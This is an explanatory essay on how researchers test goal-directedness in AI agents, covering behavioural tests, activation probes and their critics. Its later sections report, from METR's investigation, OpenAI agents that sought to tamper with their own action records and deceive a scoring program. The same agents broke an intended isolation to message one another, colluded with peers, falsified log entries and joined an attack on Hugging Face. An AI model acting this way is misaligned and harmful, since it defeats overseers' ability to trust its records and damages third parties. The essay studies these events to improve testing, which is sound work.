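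Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A tester could check this by calling the same object a brick. If the association explains the behaviour, the model should be less likely to move towards the brick.

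Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares and usually placed the model and its goal within two steps of their true positions. The researchers treated the map decoded by the probe as the model's beliefs about the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

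Comparing a model's moves with the grid decoded from its activations is a good way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, but the evidence is still weak. On average, about 87% of the model's moves were right for the real grid and only 82.5% for the decoded one, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as right. Altering the activations in a single layer at the places the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The probes found information about the grid, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it in that form.

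### Objections to both methods

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by testing behaviour or by probing internal states. Some of their objections to behavioural tests concern unusual cases. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. The best reply is that these tests are uninformative, and the tester should put cheese in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues' measure already gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say such problems are easy to address.

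A harder problem is how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Every answer leads to further questions, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that testers can define goals precisely enough outside simple examples.

Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that a test only needs to separate goals that predict different behaviour in the situations they care about, as the passable wall in CoinRun did for two goals. The result is a claim about a limited range of situations, such as "this agent runs right, even past the wall", which other observers can check. This reply is less reassuring when the situations that matter most are too dangerous to stage.

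Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most methods study one agent at a time. If two mice compete for cheese, one of them may move away from it as a bluff or because it is bad at following a scent. Each mouse has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations for modeling this soon become unmanageable. A tester can avoid some of them by replacing one mouse with a robot that follows a fixed path, but that test would not reveal a goal that the mouse pursues only when it has a real competitor.

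Their main objection to probing is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, so they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

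That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, which makes their raw weights hard to compare. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the activations of a single model. Classifying points also isn't a goal in the sense used here, because the networks had no environment to act on. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their probes may be at fault, though they think there is a deeper reason.

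Critics of probing have a stronger argument, which is that an agent's goal may depend partly on the world outside it. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a probe might then find "yellow" inside the mouse but nothing about cheese. A behavioural test can help here. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was following the colour more than the shape. Defenders of probing can accept the argument and use probes to suggest goals, which they then test by changing the agent's surroundings.

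Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers run realistic simulations of many interacting agents and study how goal-directed behaviour develops in them, without first trying to find goals inside any single agent. This could reveal effects that a test of one agent would miss. They admit they are uncertain how well a simulation represents real use, especially as people keep finding new uses for AI agents. Observers would still have to guess at goals, because one of the features to be studied is persistence, and an observer has to say what an agent is persisting in. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful if testers state the assumptions behind them, so in practice they disagree less with people who use those measures than it first appears.

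### Prompts, talk and tests

Unlike an animal or a thermostat, a language model can get a new goal from a sentence. In the block-building tests, the goal of building a tower came from the instructions. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its performance improved but stayed far below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. A finding about goals therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, much as a thermostat's reference value depends on its dial. To find goals that come from training, a tester can vary the prompt and see what stays the same. The model's pursuit of the useless key may have come from training, because nothing in the task gave it a reason to fetch the key.

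A model's statements about its goals are also weak evidence. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often explain what they want and why, so a model can give a convincing account of what it will do whether or not it will act that way. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but took no more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that. An observer who read only the plan would have thought the model more careful than it was. The hunger striker's words were better evidence because she also refused food.

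A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with an undesirable goal could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, if that served its goal. Clever Hans responded to his questioners without intending to deceive them, but a language model can read about the test and reason about how somebody will mark it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured what such reasoning can lead to in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the records of about 1,300 runs by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity test. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and estimates with looser criteria came to around half. In the cases METR saw, the intended target of the deception was the program that marked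 the test, not human readers. The results show that a model's ideas about how it will be marked can affect both its behaviour and the evidence it leaves. They don't measure how often models notice a disguised test, because the agents had been told how to complete this one.

A tester can hide the perturbation in what looks like ordinary work and compare the results with those of an obvious test. If the results differ, the obvious test measured how the agent behaves when it expects to be evaluated. If they match, the agent may behave the same way whether or not it expects to be evaluated, or it may have recognised both tests.

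### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of the agents in METR's investigation found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 later went far outside their test and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent's official task was to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited.

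METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scoring program worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported a different account from OpenAI, which said the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had also expected this, as she explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), but the investigation changed her mind.

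The best evidence for this is that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks within hours of starting to exchange messages, more than two days before the attack. This resembles the test of feeding an animal before giving it access to the lever. If the agents had only wanted flags, they should have handed them in and stopped.

Their messages and reasoning suggest that the agents did not submit the flags they had because they believed the scoring program would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags. A model based only on the real scoring rules would therefore have predicted their behaviour wrongly.

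The agents' actions also fit this account. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, because they thought that seeing a flag too early would spoil a later attempt to make success look legitimate. An agent trying to steal answers would have no reason to avoid the flags. Before the attack, most of the agents' activity went into projects to deceive the scoring program, and the attack grew out of one of these projects.

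This evidence strongly suggests that stealing answers was not the agents' main motive, but they presumably had some further reason for learning how the scoring worked. Each agent may have wanted a passing score for itself, but some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and Cotra reports that several ended their runs early as a result. METR found that many joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

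A reader commenting on Cotra's post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful. This would explain much of what the agents did, but it explains less well why some gave up their own chance of success, unless they had come to treat the group's task as their own.

There are also reasons for caution about the records. They were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which could have made those agents' motives seem more reasonable than they were. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR noticed were small, obvious experiments, but better ones would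 have been harder to find.

Above all, METR could study only what had already happened. A perturbation test would put new agents in the same position and tell some of them, credibly, that the flag alone would decide their score. If METR is right, those agents should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. The test could tell other agents that nobody would score their own run. Those that wanted a good score for themselves should then stop, while those that wanted to help their peers should carry on. METR could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
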